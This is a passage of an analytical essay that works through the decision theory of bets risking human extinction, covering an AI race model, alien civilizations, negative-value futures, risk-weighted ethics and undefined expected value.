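
−(1 − π)D.

A country does better by going first if the leader's payoff is higher. The catastrophe term is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels out, leaving the condition V > I/π. The catastrophe therefore has no effect on the decision to race, however severe it would be.

A country with no rival would deploy only if its own expected payoff were positive, which requires V > (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", because countries in it deploy even though they expect to end up worse off than if nobody had. A planner who counted both countries' losses would set an even higher threshold, (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π.

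Suppose the risk is 10%, deployment costs 1 and each country loses 100 in a catastrophe. The racers deploy once the prize is worth 1.1. A country without a rival would wait until it was worth 12, and the planner until 23. If the catastrophe is ten times worse, the racers still deploy at 1.1, but the other two thresholds rise to 112 and 223, which widens the suicide region.

The danger of a catastrophe can even speed up the race if each country trusts itself more than its rival. Suppose a country puts the chance of a safe AI at 90% if it deploys first and 80% if its rival does. If a catastrophe would be a loss of 100, going first cuts the expected loss from 20 to 10. That reduction is more than the cost of deployment, so the country would go first even without a prize. For these reasons, Tan doubts that a limited AI disaster would slow the race. It might convince everyone that the danger was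 real, but it wouldn't change who gained by going first.

A rival reduces each racer's stake because refusing to bet no longer protects the future, even though the future is worth as much as before. Suppose the future is worth 1,000 to a country if nobody bets, 1,050 if it bets and wins, and 950 if its rival bets and wins. Without a rival, the stake is 1,000 and the break-even risk is 4.8%, so the country should refuse a 20% risk. If the rival will otherwise bet at a 20% risk, the stake falls to 0.8 × 950, or 760, and the break-even risk rises to 28%, so betting first becomes the better choice. If the rival is willing to run a 50% risk, the stake is 475 and the break-even risk is 55%.

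This result assumes that holding back achieves nothing. In Tan's model, the follower's rival deploys at once and at the same risk. If holding back might lead the rival to do the same, the catastrophe no longer cancels out. In the example with a 20% risk on both sides, the country should hold back if doing so has more than a one-in-three chance of stopping the rival. If winning and losing the race are worth 1,005 and 995 instead, a 4% chance is enough.

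Tan cites a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which restraint can be stable if the harm from a misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. He says his result differs because they model the choice before a race begins, while he models a race already under way. But even during a race, a country could wait for as long as reliable monitoring showed that its rival wasn't ready to deploy. Tan agrees, though he warns that a country might rush out an unsafe AI if it learned that its rival was about to finish.

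Tan therefore proposes changing the payoffs. A country could post collateral that it would lose by deploying an AI without a safety certificate. To raise the racers' threshold to the planner's, the expected penalty would have to equal that of losing 2D, twice the loss from a global catastrophe, and Tan concedes that nobody could post that much. A treaty to share the prize would work without collateral. In the example with a 10% risk and a catastrophe with a loss of 100, guaranteeing the follower 48% of the prize would be enough to make the racers wait as long as the planner would.

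## When the future is worth little without the bet

The commenter who criticized Rogero's coinflip conceded that the bet might be worth discussing if the value lost with the universe were close to zero. The commenter said this would require an extinction risk above 50%, a universe with no other sapient species, and near-certainty about both. The commenter gave no derivation, but readers can test each condition with the break-even formula.

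### Betting as a rescue

Suppose that humanity will soon die out with probability d if nobody bets, and that its future is worth F if it escapes. The stake is then (1 − d)F. If winning removes the danger and changes nothing else, the prize is F, and the break-even risk is

q* = 1 − (1 − d)F/F = d.

A fair coin is therefore worth tossing if the danger is above 50%, which is presumably where the commenter's figure comes from. If the danger were Ord's one in six, the highest acceptable risk would be 17%.

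All of this depends on the win removing the danger. If the danger remains, humanity still has to survive it after winning, so 1 − d multiplies both V0 and V1 and cancels out of the break-even risk. A prize that doubles F then has a break-even risk of 50%, whether d is 1% or 99%. If the win only lowers the danger from d to e, the break-even risk is (d − e)/(1 − e). With d at 60%, halving the danger justifies a risk of up to 43%, so the 50% risk of a fair coin is too high.

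Even at the commenter's threshold, the potential loss is far from zero. When d is 50%, the stake is half of everything humanity could achieve, and the bet breaks even only because the prize is twice as large.

A bet of this kind is an attempt to save humanity, so the case for it depends on there being no safer way to do that. With d at 60%, tossing a fair coin raises humanity's chance of survival from 40% to 50%. But if a research program could cut the danger to 45% without putting anyone at risk, running it instead of tossing the coin would give humanity a 55% chance. Someone who cites a high extinction risk as a reason to gamble also has to show that no safer option, including waiting, would do as well.

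Losing the bet kills everyone now, while the danger may take decades to arrive. If the years before it arrives are worth K, the stake is (1 − d)F + dK, and the break-even risk falls to d(1 − K/F). For a future of 10,000 years and a danger a century away, that lowers the break-even risk by only 1%. The reduction is much larger for someone who counts only people now alive. Those people have about 40 years left on average, and a disaster 20 years away would leave them roughly half of that, so the break-even risk is about half of d.

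### Who else is in the universe

Other civilizations matter to the coinflip because each runs its own risk of extinction, while losing the Flipper's bet destroys them all. Suppose winning doubles the value of humanity's future and does nothing for anyone else. If we are alone, V0 is 1 and V1 is 2, so the break-even risk is 50%. If other civilizations' futures are together worth nine times as much as ours, V0 is 10 and V1 is 11, so the break-even risk drops to 9%. If those civilizations exist, a high risk of human extinction also does little to justify betting. Removing a 60% chance of our extinction would justify a 60% risk if we were alone, but only a 6% risk if they existed.

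Most bets that people could actually make would endanger only humanity. Other civilizations then have the opposite effect, because they might replace some of what we would have achieved. Ruin no longer counts as zero. If it leaves behind a future worth R, the break-even risk becomes

q* = (V1 − V0)/(V1 − R).

If a bet would double humanity's future, and others would replace 90% of what is lost should it fail, R is 0.9 and the break-even risk is 1/1.1, or about 91%.

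That figure assumes that nobody else would have used the resources humanity hopes to win. Suppose instead that the prize is stars that others would have settled anyway, getting 90% as much value from them as we would. Refusing the bet is then worth 1.9 in total, winning is worth 2, and ruin is worth 1.8. The break-even risk is back at 50%, because neighbors who could replace us also make our expansion less valuable.

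Nobody knows whether such neighbors exist. Mogensen cites an estimate of 10^20 Earth-like planets in the observable universe, including 10^9 in the Milky Way. Earth formed later than about 80% of them, so life has had plenty of time to develop elsewhere, yet no one has found any sign of it. Perhaps complex animals are common but technological cultures are rare.

How rare other civilizations are matters a great deal. If one Earth-like planet in 10^12 produced a civilization, there would be about 100 million civilizations in the observable universe, but only about a one-in-1,000 chance of another in our galaxy. Destroying the universe would then be vastly worse than destroying humanity, even though no other civilization would be close enough to replace us soon. The lack of visible aliens is fairly good evidence against nearby civilizations but much weaker evidence against distant ones, so it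 can't justify confidence that the Flipper's coin would kill only us.

A successor might also come from Earth. An engineered pandemic would probably spare animals only distantly related to us, and complex life may survive here for another billion years. But only one genus in Earth's history has developed a technological culture that builds on itself, so a second is not guaranteed. If AI caused the extinction, the AI might be the successor, and Mogensen notes that its values would be much harder to predict than ours. If the AI's future were half as bad as ours would have been good, R would be −0.5, and the break-even risk for doubling humanity's future would fall from 50% to 40%.

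### Futures that are bad on balance

A long future full of people could also have a low expected value if suffering canceled out most of the happiness. It could even have a negative value, which would make extinction an improvement. If winning would turn a bad future into a good one, the bet is worth taking at any risk. But if winning only produces more of the same, the usual reasoning reverses. Suppose a pessimist playing Cowen's game values the future at −1. A second Earth makes it −2, so playing has an expected value of 0.51 × −2, or −1.02. The pessimist should refuse, by the same 2% margin that leads an optimist to accept, and should play only if the risk of ruin is above 50%.

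The evidence is mixed on how good life is now. In an international survey that Mogensen cites, about 84% of people called themselves very happy or quite happy, though some philosophers think such reports are exaggerated. Animals' lives are harder to assess. American farms raised nearly 9 billion chickens for meat in 2007. Some writers think these chickens have the most wretched lives of any farm animal, while others have concluded that the farms do not cause suffering on a large scale. Human activity has also sharply reduced the number of wild vertebrates, and whether that is good or bad depends on whether those animals' lives are worth living.

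The choice of moral theory can matter as much as these facts. Total utilitarianism adds up everyone's welfare, so any life worth living makes the world better. It therefore seems to imply that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Critical-level utilitarianism can avoid this by counting only how far each life exceeds some positive level.

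Mogensen applies the critical-level view to Robin Hanson's forecast of an economy run by digital copies of human minds, many of which would exist for only minutes or hours. Suppose such a future contained a billion long lives with a welfare of 100 each and a trillion brief copies with a welfare of 1 each. On the total view, this future is worth 1.1 trillion. With a critical level of 2, each copy counts as −1, and the future is worth about −0.9 trillion.

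### Can caution favor extinction?

Someone who thinks a good future is much more likely than a bad one might still prefer extinction. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, shows how with a simple model of four futures, whose value is measured in years of extremely happy life.

| Future | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 1 in 100,000 | 10^19 |
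| Middling | about 99% | 10^11 |
| Extinction within a century | 1% | 10^4 |
| Long and miserable | 1 in 10 million | −10^19 |

The expected value is about 10^14, nearly all of it from the long happy future, which is 100 times as likely as the miserable one. If we instead square the probability of each improvement, using Buchak's risk-weighted rule, the weight on the happy future shrinks from one in 100,000 to one in 10 billion, while the weight on the miserable one roughly doubles. The happy future then adds only 10^9 and the middling one about 10^11, but the miserable one subtracts 2 × 10^12. The stake becomes about −1.9 × 10^12, so extinction looks better than survival.

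Mogensen calculates that raising the probabilities to any power above about 1.38 produces this result. A power of 1.38 reflects fairly mild caution. Someone who used it in their own life would prefer a sure gain of 39 to an even chance of 100 or nothing.

Pettigrew thinks the problem may extend to people who don't mind risk themselves. In his example, a mountaineer leading a roped party of eight must decide, without consulting the others, whether to attempt a dangerous section. Three of the eight would want to turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back even though the majority would go on, because a choice that could seriously harm people should give extra weight to the most cautious of them. He doesn't conclude that anyone should hasten extinction. He is agnostic about what to conclude, and expects many readers to reject the underlying theory of value or the consequentialist ethics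 instead.

In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) instead explain the mountaineer's duty as a duty not to expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent. This also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who has consented, without first finding out how cautious the patient is in general.

Deferring to future people is even harder because our choices affect who will exist and how they will feel about risk. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine someone deciding when to have a child. A child born in the parent's turbulent twenties would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up cautious. A different child, born in the parent's stable thirties, would certainly have a satisfactory life but would grow up to love risk. Either choice would be wrong by the standards of the resulting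 child, because the cautious child's attitude favors the certain satisfactory life and the risk-loving child's attitude favors the gamble.

I think their most damaging objection is the practical one, that extinction is a very inefficient way to prevent a miserable future. In Pettigrew's model, raising the chance of extinction by one percentage point lowers the chance of long-run misery by only about 1% in relative terms. Work against totalitarianism or factory farming that lowered it by 2% would do more good without killing anyone. Even with squared probabilities, the stake becomes positive again if the chance of the miserable future falls below about one in 200 million, a twentieth of Pettigrew's figure. Attempts to cause extinction would also probably involve war or dangerous technology, which could make a miserable future more likely if some people survived.

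Mogensen also argues that Pettigrew's model makes extinction look safer than it is, because it leaves out animals, whatever might replace us, and the rest of the universe. When Mogensen adds a 20% chance of 10^25 units of happiness elsewhere and a 20% chance of the same amount of misery, survival ranks above extinction even for someone who raises probabilities to the 21st power.

### When only the deaths count

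*If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres 2025) distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it caused suffering or cut lives short. People who hold a "further-loss view" think the absence of later generations would be bad too, perhaps astronomically so. Torres holds an "equivalence view", according to which extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths it involves. On this view, humanity could disappear without anything bad happening if everyone freely decided not to have children.

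Like the person-affecting view, an equivalence view still counts the deaths of everyone now alive. Losing the bet would do almost no harm only if it meant a peaceful and voluntary end, which no coin toss can bring about. Torres also describes "pro-extinctionists", who think it would be better if humanity didn't exist. Most still agree that killing people would be bad, and many reject any method that involves it, so they have reason to refuse the coinflip too.

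A related view, the procreation asymmetry, holds that creating a miserable person makes the world worse but creating a happy person doesn't make it better. Mogensen argues that this doesn't imply that the future has negative value, though it seems to, since some future people will be miserable and the happy ones will add nothing. The argument starts with one person whose welfare is 5. According to the asymmetry, adding two people with a welfare of 1 each makes the world no worse. Changing the newcomers' welfare to −1 and 5 keeps the same people and raises their total welfare, so it is plausibly an improvement. The final world therefore can't be worse than the original, even though it contains a life not worth living.

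Happy lives can thus absorb the badness of miserable ones. They can also absorb other goods in the same way, which makes it harder to show that survival is better than extinction. A believer in the asymmetry may have to say that the two can't be ranked, in which case the stake couldn't be assigned any value, even a low one.

Average utilitarianism can also make a long future worth little. Suppose that 100 billion people have lived so far with an average welfare of 50, and that a trillion more would live at the same level. Their lives would leave the average unchanged, so losing them would not make the outcome worse. If their welfare were 60 instead, the average would rise to about 59. But if the average also includes all the wild animals that have ever lived, and their lives were mostly bad, almost any human future would raise it.

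Even people who count later generations in full might accept extinction in return for something good enough. Da Silva argues that, on most plausible consequentialist theories, large enough gains to the present generation could make up for the loss. The gains would have to be enormous. If the future is worth 10,000 years of today's world and living people have 40 years left, each of those 40 years would have to be 250 times as good as a year is now. In *A good exit*, Handfield expects that impartial reasons will eventually favor ending our species rather than prolonging it. The last generations would then have reason to continue mainly because of their own attachments and projects. But such a change in the distant future does not make the stake small today.

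### How confident would a player have to be?

The commenter also required near-certainty, arguing that a player knows the odds of a coin exactly but can only estimate the danger to humanity. Uncertainty about the danger doesn't matter in itself. If d is equally likely to be 30% or 90%, and F is the same in both cases, the break-even risk for removing the danger is the average, 60%.

Humanity probably has the most to lose in the cases where it is safest. Suppose a player is 90% confident that humanity has a 90% chance of dying out soon and would last only another 1,000 years if it escaped. The player gives the other 10% to a hopeful view, in which the chance of dying out soon is 10% and the future is otherwise worth a million years. The overall chance of dying out soon is 82%, but the future without the bet is still worth about 90,000 years on average, and removing the danger would raise that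 to only about 101,000. The break-even risk is therefore 11%. The hopeful view accounts for nearly all of the average, as it does when the background risk is uncertain. A fair coin would be worth tossing only if the player were about 99.9% confident in the grim view.

A player must also be very confident that we are alone before betting the whole universe. If there is a 1% chance that other civilizations' futures are worth 1,000 times as much as ours, the expected stake is 11 times humanity's future, and a bet to double our part breaks even at an 8% risk of losing everything. So the commenter was right to ask for near certainty, at least for a bet like Rogero's.

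Few people are certain about moral theory either, so a player may have to average across rival theories, as with bounded and unbounded value. For the future of digital copies, equal confidence in the total and critical-level views gives an average of 0.1 trillion, a small stake. But 60% confidence in the total view raises the average to 0.3 trillion, and 60% confidence in the critical-level view lowers it to −0.1 trillion. When a stake is small because large goods and bads cancel out, a slight change of opinion can multiply it or reverse its sign.

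Mogensen points out that splitting one's confidence among the serious options in this way tends to lower the value assigned to the future. Some theories count inequality as bad and others as neutral, but no plausible theory counts it as good. Similarly, plausible critical levels are zero or positive.

The theories may also use different scales. In a large population, adding one more person hardly changes average welfare but can still change the total substantially. Theories that add up welfare can therefore outweigh theories that average it, even for someone who finds the averaging theories more plausible. One remedy is to rescale the theories so that each has equal weight over the available options before weighting them by confidence. In a choice between betting and refusing, the player then picks the option favored by the theories that together hold more than half of their confidence. A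 theory would have the same influence whether it implied that ruin meant losing 8 billion lives or 10^30. But this remedy applies only to moral uncertainty. A small chance that the future will in fact be long and good still raises the stakes within every theory that values such a future.

### A future with no expected value

Expected value itself may fail. Wilkinson (2022), in *The unexpected value of the future*, explains the problem with a gamble called the Pasadena game. It has a 1/2 chance of a value of 2, a 1/4 chance of −2, a 1/8 chance of 8/3, and so on, with gains and losses alternating. Multiplying each value by its probability gives the series

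1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

The sum of the terms approaches 0.69 when we add them in this order. If we take two positive terms for every negative one, it approaches 1.04, and other orders can produce any total. Nothing about the game makes one order correct, so the game has no expected value. Any prospect with even a small chance of leading to such a game also has no expected value.

Wilkinson grants that we may be entitled to assume nobody will ever play the Pasadena game. He relies more on a model of the distant future. Beyond some date, perhaps 1,000 or a billion years away, we have no specific evidence about what will happen, but it would be overconfident to give humanity no chance of surviving that long. He models later humanity as separate clusters of civilization that can reproduce, and argues that our evidence supports a probability distribution under which the future's total value has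 no expected value.

If he is right, V0 and V1 are both undefined, and so is the break-even risk. We can still evaluate a safe improvement, such as one extra good year whatever else happens, by looking only at the difference between the options, because the rest of the future is the same either way. This doesn't work for a bet that could end humanity, because the difference then includes a chance of losing the entire future, whose expected value we can't calculate.

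Wilkinson finds that existing extensions of expected value theory can't compare such prospects either, and proposes a stronger one that can. He argues that it makes an even stronger case than the usual theory for prioritizing the far future. Another solution is to adopt the right kind of sensitivity to risk, or an upper and lower limit on value, so that the extreme outcomes no longer dominate. The stake then has a definite size, which depends on how much weight the player gives to those extremes. A player who can't calculate the value of the future still has no grounds for treating it as zero.
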